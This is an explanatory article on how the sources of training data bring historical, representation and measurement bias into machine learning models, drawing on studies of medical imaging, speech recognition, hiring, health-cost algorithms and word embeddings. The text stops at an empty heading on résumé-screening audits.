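# How the Sources of Training Data Carry Historical and Representation Bias into Deployed Machine Learning Systems

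## What are provenance, historical bias and representation bias?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The examples are the training data, and the finished program is a model. A bank can build a model from old loan files to predict who will repay, and a technology company can build a chatbot from trillions of words of text. In both cases the model picks up patterns in its examples, including some its developers did not want. It may make more mistakes about people who seldom appear in the data, or repeat discriminatory decisions recorded in the data.

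Developers who discover such a problem often look at the dataset first, but the cause can be hard to find there, as Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues note in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The usual diagnosis, that "the data is biased", is of little help. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) objected that the phrase treats a dataset as a fixed object and leaves out the process that produced it. They named seven sources of harm, from collecting data to using the finished model, and other researchers have adopted the scheme, as in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022).

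### Features, labels and errors

Suresh and Guttag explain the process with a loan approval system. Its developers first choose a target population, the people the data should represent, such as everyone in one state who has ever applied for a loan. They can rarely collect records on all of these people, so they take a sample. For each person in the sample, they record features, such as income, occupation and number of credit cards, and a label, which is the answer the model must learn to predict. The label might be whether the person paid back an earlier loan. With records on 1,000 people, the developers might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and hold back 300 for a final test.

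During training, the program adjusts itself until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. It has no way to check whether a label is true. If the file of someone who repaid a loan says "defaulted", training treats "defaulted" as the right answer. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, start out the same way, except that the label is the next piece of the text, so nobody has to write the answers by hand.

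The bank uses the model on the people who actually apply, called the use population. They may not resemble the people in the training sample.

A model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an approved applicant who fails to repay, and a false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid. Applicants worry about false negatives and lenders about false positives. The false negative rate is the share of people who would have repaid whom the model wrongly rejects. The true positive rate is the share of that same group whom it rightly approves, so these two rates add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of people who would *not* have repaid whom the model wrongly approves. Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention, and it can change which error harms the person being judged. When a court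 uses a model to flag dangerous defendants, for example, the false positives are the people it wrongly flags.

Researchers look for bias by comparing these rates across groups. Suppose 900 men and 100 women would repay, and the model approves 810 of those men and 70 of those women. The true positive rate is 90% for men and 70% for women, a group gap of 20 percentage points. The overall rate is 88%, which looks fine, so a developer who reports only that figure will miss the gap.

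### Provenance and composition

A dataset's provenance is the history of who produced its records, for what purpose, and how people selected, labelled, filtered and passed them on. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance more generally, as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing or delivering a thing. Its example is a used car that was designed in Japan, built in Korea, shipped to Boston, sold, driven and serviced. A buyer might want to know any of this before paying for the car.

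*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines data provenance for language models in much the same way, as the record of a dataset's origins, history and transformations. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" only for where data came from and "lineage" for what happened to it afterwards, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts lineage as one part of provenance, alongside ownership and custody. The wider sense, which includes what happens to data after collection, is the useful one for studying bias, because filtering out a dialect after collection excludes its speakers as thoroughly as never collecting it.

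Composition, by contrast, is what the dataset contains. Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, with separate headings for composition and collection. Under composition, they ask what the entries represent, how many there are, and which subpopulations appear and in what proportions. Under collection, they ask how the data was acquired, who did the work and what they were paid, and whether the data came from the people concerned or through third parties.

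Two datasets can have the same composition but different provenance. Suppose two hiring datasets each cover 5,000 men and 5,000 women and have the same columns. In one, the label is a manager's impression after an interview. In the other, it is the score on a work test that examiners marked without knowing the candidate's name. The difference that matters for a model is how the labels were produced, and if nobody recorded that, counting the men and women in each dataset won't reveal it.

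### Four routes into a dataset

Developers get training data in three main ways, and organisations that build models for their own use often have a fourth.

Scraped data comes from crawlers, programs that copy public web pages automatically. Many developers do not need to run their own, because Common Crawl, a free public archive, regularly publishes snapshots of part of the web. The data collected depends on who publishes online and which pages a crawler reaches.

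Vendor-bought data is data that a customer pays a company to provide. The company may license an existing archive, sell data it already has, recruit people to record or write material to order, or supply workers to label the customer's own data. When people are hired to produce or label data, much of the result depends on whom the vendor hires and what instructions they get.

Synthetic data comes from a model or a simulator. Ziems and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on instructions generated with OpenAI's larger model GPT-3.5. Such data reflects whatever the generator learned from its own training examples.

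The fourth route is an institution's own records. Hospitals have patient files, banks have loan files, and employers have old applications. Staff made these records to run the institution rather than to train a model, so the records cover only people the institution dealt with. The "correct answers" in them are often the institution's own past decisions. User conversations stored by an AI company are also records of this kind.

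In practice, training data comes from a mix of sources. The European Union requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sorts the sources into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and other data. If a dataset fits several categories, the company normally lists it only under the one it considers most relevant, and it does not have to disclose the exact mix.

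OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data in every category: text from Common Crawl, pages from OpenAI's own crawler, private third-party datasets, conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, material created by vendors and hired professionals, and synthetic data from three earlier models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was itself trained on Common Crawl text, other crawled pages and the output of GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Scraped text therefore reaches GPT-6 Astra both directly and through one or two generations of synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the same range of sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired.

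Purchased data can have the same kind of hidden chain of sources. When Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023, it said it had trained the model mainly on its licensed picture library, Adobe Stock, and presented it as commercially safer than rivals such as Midjourney, whose maker had scraped pictures from across the internet. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that Adobe had also trained Firefly on AI-generated images, including some from those rivals. These images made up about 5% of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*, and were included because contributors had been selling them through Adobe Stock. Some of Firefly's training pictures were therefore synthetic and descended from scraped photographs. The label "licensed"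 was accurate but described only how Adobe had obtained them. Vendors can also sell scraped photographs directly.

### Three kinds of bias in data

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm. Historical bias, representation bias and measurement bias arise while people produce the data, and the other four come from how developers build, test and deploy the model. They note that the categories overlap, and several can affect one dataset.

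Historical bias is harm that results from learning the world as it is or was, and it can occur even when sampling and measurement are perfect. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from large amounts of text to represent words. The program accurately captures how people wrote, so "nurse" ends up close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Embeddings computed from a given decade's text reflect the prejudices of that decade.

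Representation bias occurs when the training sample underrepresents some part of the population, so the model generalizes poorly to that part. Suresh and Guttag distinguish three ways this can happen.

1. The target population does not match the use population. Data that represents Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, and data from the Boston of thirty years ago may not represent Boston today.
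2. The target population matches, but it contains small groups. If a medical dataset covers adults aged 18 to 40, pregnant people may be only 5% of it. Even a perfect sample leaves the model with few examples of them, and it will probably be less reliable for them.
3. The sampling is uneven. A model of an infectious disease may be meant for all adults, while the only available records are of people who seemed ill enough for a doctor to test.

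The case of the pregnant patients is easy to overlook because their share of the data matches their share of the population. But the data doesn't include enough of them for the model to learn from, so even a representative sample can have representation bias.

Measurement bias concerns what developers record about the people they sample. Developers often can't directly measure what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, such as a credit score for creditworthiness or a grade average for success at university. A proxy can oversimplify what it represents, as the grade average probably does. The method of measurement can also differ between groups. If managers watch one factory more closely than another, they will record more errors there, even if its workers don't make more. Accuracy can differ between groups too, as when developers use diagnosis as a proxy for having a disease and doctors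 miss the disease more often in some groups.

Distinguishing measurement bias from historical bias takes some care. Suppose a bank's records list lower incomes for women than for men. If the figures are right, and the women earn less because employers underpaid them, a model that refuses them loans shows historical bias. If the women earn as much as the men but the bank's form leaves out the kind of work they do, the model shows measurement bias.

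Researchers classify these biases separately from the harms they cause. Suresh and Guttag use a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017 between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm means that someone loses an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm means that a system stigmatizes or stereotypes a group, as when a chatbot assumes that every nurse is a woman. This is harder to measure because it can happen without any particular person losing anything. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and made quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some people, a separate category. These categories also overlap. A speech recognizer that fails for one accent delivers poor service, but if an employer uses it to screen interviews, it also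 keeps people from getting jobs.

### Why more data cures one problem and not another

Suresh and Guttag open their paper with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on a hospital's records to detect heart attacks and finds that it has a higher false negative rate for women, meaning it misses more of their heart attacks. She suspects that the data had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. In the second, a colleague of hers who is hiring lab technicians builds a model to predict candidates' suitability from their résumés, using human ratings of candidates as labels. The model rates far fewer women than men as suitable, so he also collects many more samples of women, but the results don't change.

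Suresh and Guttag split the making of a dataset into steps. Let $Y$ be what one wants to know, such as whether a candidate is qualified. A sampling step $s$ determines which people end up in the data. A measuring step $t$ then turns $Y$ into a recorded label $Y'$, and a similar step $r$ produces the features. The model learns to predict only $Y'$.

Collecting more women's records changes $s$, which was the source of the problem in the heart attack case. The problem in the hiring case was in $t$, and collecting more résumés doesn't change it because each new one goes through the same $t$. If raters approve 80% of qualified men but only 60% of equally qualified women, about 60 of 100 qualified women in the data will be labeled "suitable", as will about 6,000 of 10,000. The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of what the raters would say, but it doesn't remove their bias. The colleague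 has to find another label or change the ratings, for instance by having people who know the work assess candidates against fixed criteria.

Conversely, if the only problem is that women are missing from the sample, new labels or a new training objective will probably not help much. Historical bias is in $Y$ itself, or in the features, across the whole population, so more data of the same kind will probably not reduce it. Suresh and Guttag think that developers may be able to counter it by over-sampling some cases and under-sampling others, so that the dataset no longer mirrors the world.

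The researcher's success in repairing the sampling depends on the labels being correct, but a hospital's label records a doctor's diagnosis, which may be wrong. If the hospital's doctors had overlooked heart attacks in women, those women's files would be labeled "no heart attack", and adding more such files would teach the model to overlook them too. Her test results might not reveal the problem, because the test records come from the same hospital, and a prediction that repeated a doctor's mistake would be scored as correct.

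## Why does a model make more errors on groups it saw less of?

In the heart attack example, the model missed more cases in women because its training data contained few women. A small group has little weight in the average error that training minimises, and its few records can give the model a poor estimate of whatever is particular to that group. The weight depends on the group's share of the data, while the quality of the estimate depends mostly on how many records the group has, and a group that makes up 5% of a dataset might have fifty records or five million.

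### How training weighs a small group

During training, a program measures its mistakes with a loss, a number that grows as predictions get further from the labels. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss. If group $g$ supplies a share $\alpha_g$ of the records, and $L_g(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on those records, the overall average is

$$L(f) = \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(f).$$

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) also expresses a model's error in a whole population as the average of its errors on each group, weighted by the group's share of the population.

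Suppose 95% of the records come from group A and 5% from group B. Training will favour a change to the model that raises B's average loss by 10 points if it also lowers A's by more than about 0.53 points, because the overall average still falls.

B's small share of the data hurts B only if the two groups need different rules. Suppose a crude model must predict the same number for everyone, when the right number is 10 for A and 20 for B. If A supplies 95% of the records and B supplies 5%, the prediction that minimizes average squared error is $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 20 = 10.5$, which is off by 0.5 for A and by 9.5 for B. With equal shares, the model would predict 15 and be off by 5 for both groups. If the right number were 10 for everyone, B's share wouldn't matter.

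Most models are more flexible than this. If the features reveal who belongs to B, a model can learn to predict 10 for one group and 20 for the other, whatever their shares. But it still has to learn the 20 from B's few records. Rolf and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which the features have the same effect in both groups, but each group has its own starting level. The expected squared error for group $g$ is

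$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the random scatter in the outcome, $n_g$ is the group's number of records, $n$ is the total, and the last term shrinks in proportion to the number of features $d$ divided by $n$. Everyone's records help to estimate the shared effects, but only B's records help to estimate B's starting level.

Developers can also give each of B's records extra weight in the loss. This raises B's share of the average but adds no information about B. Rolf and colleagues found that the extra weight helped most when a group's share was very small, and that it helped less than starting with a better mix of records.

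### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g.$$

$N_g$ is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded features. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no model can get both right.

$B_g$ is bias in a narrow statistical sense: the error caused by the difference between the model's typical prediction and that of the best possible predictor. The typical prediction is the average or majority prediction over many random training sets. The crude model above has a large statistical bias for B.

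$V_g$ is variance, the error that arises because a different random sample of records would have produced a different model. With few records, a handful of unusual people can change the predictions a lot. (For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms also carry weights, because a chance deviation from a wrong typical prediction can make it right.)

The gap in error between the groups is the sum of their differences in variance, statistical bias and noise, and each has a different remedy. More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces statistical bias, and new variables reduce noise. More records from B can also reduce its statistical bias if they raise B's share of the data, as in the crude model, though that made the model worse for A. More records do not reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected errors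 for both unless it gets new information or makes worse predictions than it could. They set aside historical bias in the labels, so "error" here means disagreement with the recorded label, even if that label is wrong.

Chen and colleagues tried the approach on American census data, using 32,561 records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. But their fitted curves suggested that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. They suspect that the recorded features explained managers' pay better for men, in which case finer job categories might help more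 than extra records.

A model doesn't always make more errors on a smaller group. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, even though they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%.

### How error falls as records accumulate

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of data:

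$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

The first term shrinks only as the group's own count $n_g$ grows. The second shrinks as the total count $n$ grows, whichever group the new records come from. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast these terms shrink, and $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set how much each kind of data matters. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error from noise and any statistical bias that remains however much similar data the model gets.

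For an illustration, ignore the second term and suppose that both groups follow

$$\text{error} = 0.05 + n_g^{-0.5}.$$

Group A, with 9,500 records, has an error rate of about 6.0%, while group B, with 500, has one of about 9.5%. If the test data has the same mix as the training data, the overall error rate is 6.2%, which hides the gap. Doubling B's records to 1,000 lowers its error rate to about 8.2%. The next 1,000 records lower it by only one more percentage point, because halving the part of the error that more data can remove takes four times as many records.

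Now suppose that B's floor is 9% instead of 5%, perhaps because the recorded features say less about people in B.

| Records from B | B's error with a 5% floor | B's error with a 9% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| 2,000 | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 9,500 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 9.1% |

With the higher floor, B's error is still 4 points above A's when both groups have 9,500 records. Even with a million records, B's error is 9.1%, and reducing it much further requires better features or a better model.

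Rolf and colleagues show that, under their formula, even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should sample small groups at more than their share of the population if groups differ only in size, because each extra record from a small group reduces that group's error so much. In the example with equal floors and 10,000 records in total, the mix with the lowest overall error takes about 1,230 from B. Compared with proportional sampling, B's error falls to 7.8%, A's barely rises, and the overall error drops very slightly.

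The formula fits real data less neatly. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups. For pictures of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own count. For skin lesions, images of younger patients did little to reduce errors on patients aged 55 and over, but images of the older patients did reduce errors on younger ones. In the three datasets without images, the total count seemed to matter more. But quite different parameter values fitted about equally well. When the researchers used small pilot samples of book reviews to choose the best mix for a set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten attempts. The formula is more useful for understanding how error changes with the amount of data than for setting quotas.

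Similar curves appear in language models. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports on more than 100 models trained on 23 languages from five families. Each family's loss followed a power law in model size, dataset size and the family's share of the training text, and the researchers could model each family independently of the others. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) criticises this approach for assuming that training on one language improves results in another only if both belong to the same family. The disagreement is about the size of the second term in the formula, which represents the benefit from other groups' data.

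### Experiments that vary a group's share

The most direct test of this is to train the same model several times, changing only the mix of people in the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, did this with chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 diseases, and made training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. Each split had 48,568 images, with equal numbers of cases of each disease for men and women, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

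Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women, and vice versa. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, average performance on that sex was still significantly worse than with a balanced set. Yet a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. Replacing half of the women's images with men's did not measurably reduce performance on women, so either the men's images helped the model diagnose women, or the second half of the women's images added little. The results held for two other network designs and a second X-ray collection.

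However, *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), a follow-up study on chest X-rays, found that imbalance in the training data was not the only cause of the error gap between men and women. It attributed the gap mainly to factors specific to each dataset rather than to physiological differences between the sexes.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied both sex and age in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. For sex, they trained models to recognise malignant lesions on seven datasets, ranging from all male to all female, and tested them on balanced data. Their basic model did better on men when the training set was all or almost all male. It did about equally well on both sexes when the set was balanced or mostly female, and somewhat better on women when the set was all female.

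The results for age were different. AUC was highest for patients aged 50 or under in every training mix, even when they made up only 5% of the data. It was lowest for patients over 80, even when they made up 35%. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to read on older skin, in which case some of the extra error for older patients would remain even with more data. They did no significance tests, and their training set of mostly older patients was about half the size of the mostly younger one, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

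Raumanns and colleagues' result for sex also conflicts with an earlier test of a commercial skin cancer classifier, which found no significant gap between the sexes even though the training data was mostly male. That classifier was trained on more than 150,000 images, and Raumanns and colleagues think the difference in dataset size may explain the conflict. This would fit the formula, since a minority group in a very large dataset can still have many records.

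The pattern is less consistent in speech recognition. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper small, which means they trained the finished model further on new data. They used 11 sets of 2,671 audiobook recordings, and the share read by women ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. Before fine-tuning, the model got 11.7% of words wrong for women and 9.1% for men. After fine-tuning on men alone, the figures were 8.5% and 8.4%. Fine-tuning on women alone gave 7.6% for women and 9.5% for men. Results for the mixed sets were erratic, with women's error at 9.1% when women read 40% of the recordings and 7.5% when they read 70%. The test included only 33 speakers, so some of this is probably chance.

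Whisper had also been trained on a large amount of speech before the experiment, so its training included women's voices even when the fine-tuning data didn't. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on ordinary pictures, so in their all-male condition the model had been trained on no X-rays of women. This may be one reason their effect was clearer.

### When balance makes little difference

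Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a general explanation of these mixed results. They fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps while keeping the total fixed. For some groups, the share hardly affected performance. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

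The usual explanations did not predict which groups the model would improve on as their share of the fine-tuning data rose. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the original training data, but the model got no better on them. Nor did it reliably improve on groups where it started out poorly.

Alloula and colleagues propose that these errors depend on how the model represents its inputs. Before making a prediction, a neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers. If men and women with the same diagnosis end up with similar lists, a rule learned from men will also work for women, but if the lists are far apart, the model needs examples of both. They measure this separation by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

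They also prove a limit for the case where the representation stays fixed. Suppose that the distance between two groups with the same label is at most $\varepsilon$, and that developers train two final layers on datasets with different group shares. A group's accuracy can then differ between the two models by at most

$$2\varepsilon + \text{the difference in overall accuracy}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy is the same, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

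In a simple test, a model had to sort red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and changing the share of red digits made almost no difference. Changing the share of low digits had a larger effect, because a model can't work out that 2 is even from examples of 7 and 8. On the real datasets, too, a group's share of the data mattered more when the group was more separated. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. Most of these tests used models that had already seen every group, and the effects were larger when the researchers trained models from scratch.

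The variety of a group's records can matter as well as their number. *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024) tested models that outline organs in abdominal scans and found that a model trained on men outlined women's kidneys better than one trained on women. The men's organs varied more in size, so the model trained on them may have learned to handle a wider range of cases.

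Error rates can also differ between groups when the training data is balanced, if the groups need different rules or one is harder to predict. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025), skin lesion models still performed unequally across skin tones after training on balanced data. Training a separate model for each of three skin tone groups improved AUC for all three and narrowed the gaps. This isn't a general solution, because each model can no longer learn from the other groups' records. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models on their own dataset, error rates went up for every group.

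Sometimes the gap comes from the cutoff that turns a model's score into a decision. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals, using one cutoff per model for all patients. The study found no significant racial difference in AUC in any model at either hospital, although its tests could have missed modest differences. But at one hospital, the groups with the most and fewest false positives typically differed by 12 false positives per 100 images without the finding being tested for. Among patients under 40 there, the typical model gave false positives on 28% of such images for White patients and 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients. It also caught 70% of real findings in the White patients and 50% in the Hispanic or Latino patients. The Hispanic or Latino patients' scores were lower overall,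 so the same cutoff was stricter for them.

Lotfinia and colleagues then trained new encoders, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers, on either the hospital's natural racial mix or a balanced one. The typical gap in false positive rates within a hospital was 8.9 points with the natural mix and 9.6 with the balanced one. Even an untrained encoder with random settings gave a gap of 9.3 points. However, the balanced set was much smaller, and the classifiers that made the final predictions still learned from unbalanced data, so the experiment did not test the effect of balancing all the training data. The researchers suggest that hospitals check the cutoff for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing it would help.

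## How does a model learn past discrimination from its records?

A model that matches every recorded label makes no errors in the sense used so far, but it can still treat people unfairly if those labels record discrimination. Past discrimination gets into training data in three main ways: biased decisions can become the labels, unequal treatment can distort the quantities that developers use as proxies, and text can associate groups of people with particular roles.

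### Labels that record past decisions

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied to an employer, and half of each group were qualified. The managers hired 80% of the qualified men, 50% of the qualified women and nobody else, for a total of 400 men and 250 women. If a developer uses these decisions as labels, 40% of the men and 25% of the women will count as "suitable".

Suppose the data also includes each applicant's gender and enough detail to tell who was qualified. An accurate model of the managers' decisions will give every qualified man a score of 80%, every qualified woman 50% and everyone else zero. The average scores are 40% for men and 25% for women, the same as in the records. Collecting more records would not change this, as in the earlier case of the lab technicians.

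A test on held-out records won't reveal the problem either, since the labels in those records came from the same managers. To find it, the employer would need evidence of who was qualified that didn't come from the managers.

Using the model can make the discrimination worse. If the employer fills the same 650 jobs by taking the highest scores first, it will hire all 500 qualified men and only 150 women, 100 fewer than the managers hired.

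Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool after it turned out to discriminate against women. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites the case as an example of naively training a model on past data to decide future outcomes, and warns that a biased tool's choices become training data for the next round. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that a hiring algorithm only gets feedback on the people the employer hired, so the new data can't show how a woman it wrongly rejected would have done in the job.

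In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the hiring example shows measurement bias, because "hired" is a poor proxy for "qualified", especially for women. If employers had instead kept women out of job training, fewer women would be qualified. A model that correctly predicted this and shut women out of jobs would then show historical bias.

### Deleting the gender column

Deleting the gender column is an obvious remedy, and in the example it works if nothing else in the data reveals gender. The managers hired 650 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, so the model gives every qualified applicant a score of 65%.

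But résumés usually contain other clues. Suppose the phrase "people manager" appears on 80% of the women's résumés and 20% of the men's, whatever their qualifications, and the managers paid no attention to it. Among qualified applicants, 400 women and 100 men used the phrase. The managers hired 200 of those women and 80 of those men, or 56% of the group, compared with 74% of the qualified applicants who didn't use it. The model therefore learns to mark the phrase down, even though it has nothing to do with ability.

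| What the model can use | Average score, qualified men | Average score, qualified women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications and gender | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Qualifications only | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| Qualifications and the phrase | 70.4% | 59.6% | 10.8 points |

A single clue restores more than a third of the gap. Several clues together indicate gender more reliably, so the gap gets closer to the original 30 points.

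Clues to a person's race or gender are common. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often predicts race fairly accurately, and that vocabulary can reveal a lot about a person's gender or upbringing. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers, too, may infer gender from anonymised résumés.

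Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on language models by adding one line to anonymised résumés. The line mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one nearby, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college can signal more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal patterns for race, which they had found using a separate dataset. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. (The direction of this bias is the reverse of the historical one, and several other audits have found the same.)

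### Health costs as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used tool. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see its inputs, its predictions and the label it was built to predict.

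"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used an algorithm's risk scores to help select patients for a programme that provided extra care. It automatically identified patients whose scores reached the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

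The software didn't use race as an input. Its label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Although everyone in the study had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, including transport, jobs and childcare, as well as doctors' perceptions of Black patients and distrust of the health system. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores.

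To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from swapping patients, not from retraining a model. When the researchers trained new models, changing only the label, the effect was smaller but still large. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The last model was less useful for finding expensive patients. The group it chose accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by the total-cost model.

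Doctors could overrule the software, but this did little to raise the share of Black patients among those who enrolled, which was 19.2%. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with one that combined health and cost, keeping the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

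Whether the cost label had measurement bias or historical bias depends on what the developer was trying to predict. As a proxy for illness, cost had measurement bias because it understated Black patients' needs. If an insurer had wanted only to forecast its bills, cost would have been the right label because it recorded spending accurately. Using that forecast to allocate care would still have carried past underspending forward, which would be historical bias.

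### Associations in text

Language models can learn about groups without any labels for who is suitable for a job. If "nurse" often appears near "she" in the training text, a model has to learn that connection to predict the next word well. Researchers first studied this in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reported in *Science* that embeddings contain human-like biases. According to Suresh and Guttag, Garg and colleagues showed a year later that embeddings reflect prejudices about women and ethnic minorities from the decade their training text comes from.

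The standard measure is the Word Embedding Association Test. As *Bias in AI systems* explains, it uses cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two words' lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. For each word $w$, the test calculates how much closer it is to a set of male words $M$ than to a set of female words $F$:

$$s(w) = \text{average}_{m \in M}\cos(w,m) - \text{average}_{f \in F}\cos(w,f).$$

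It then compares two sets of words, such as words for careers and words for family life:

$$d = \frac{\text{average } s \text{ of career words} - \text{average } s \text{ of family words}}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all these words}}.$$

If the career words average 0.06, the family words average −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.08, then $d$ is 1.25. A value of zero would mean neither set was more "male" than the other.

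Associations like this persist in newer models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and found values of $d$ between 1.01 and 1.45 using Caliskan and colleagues' lists of gendered words. Acting as recruiters, the models gave women lower scores when the job advert used "agentic" language (words about assertiveness and leadership). "Communal" language (words about warmth and cooperation) partly reversed this. But the main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's demographic group, so the advert's wording mattered mostly when the model had that label.

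### Audits of résumé screening

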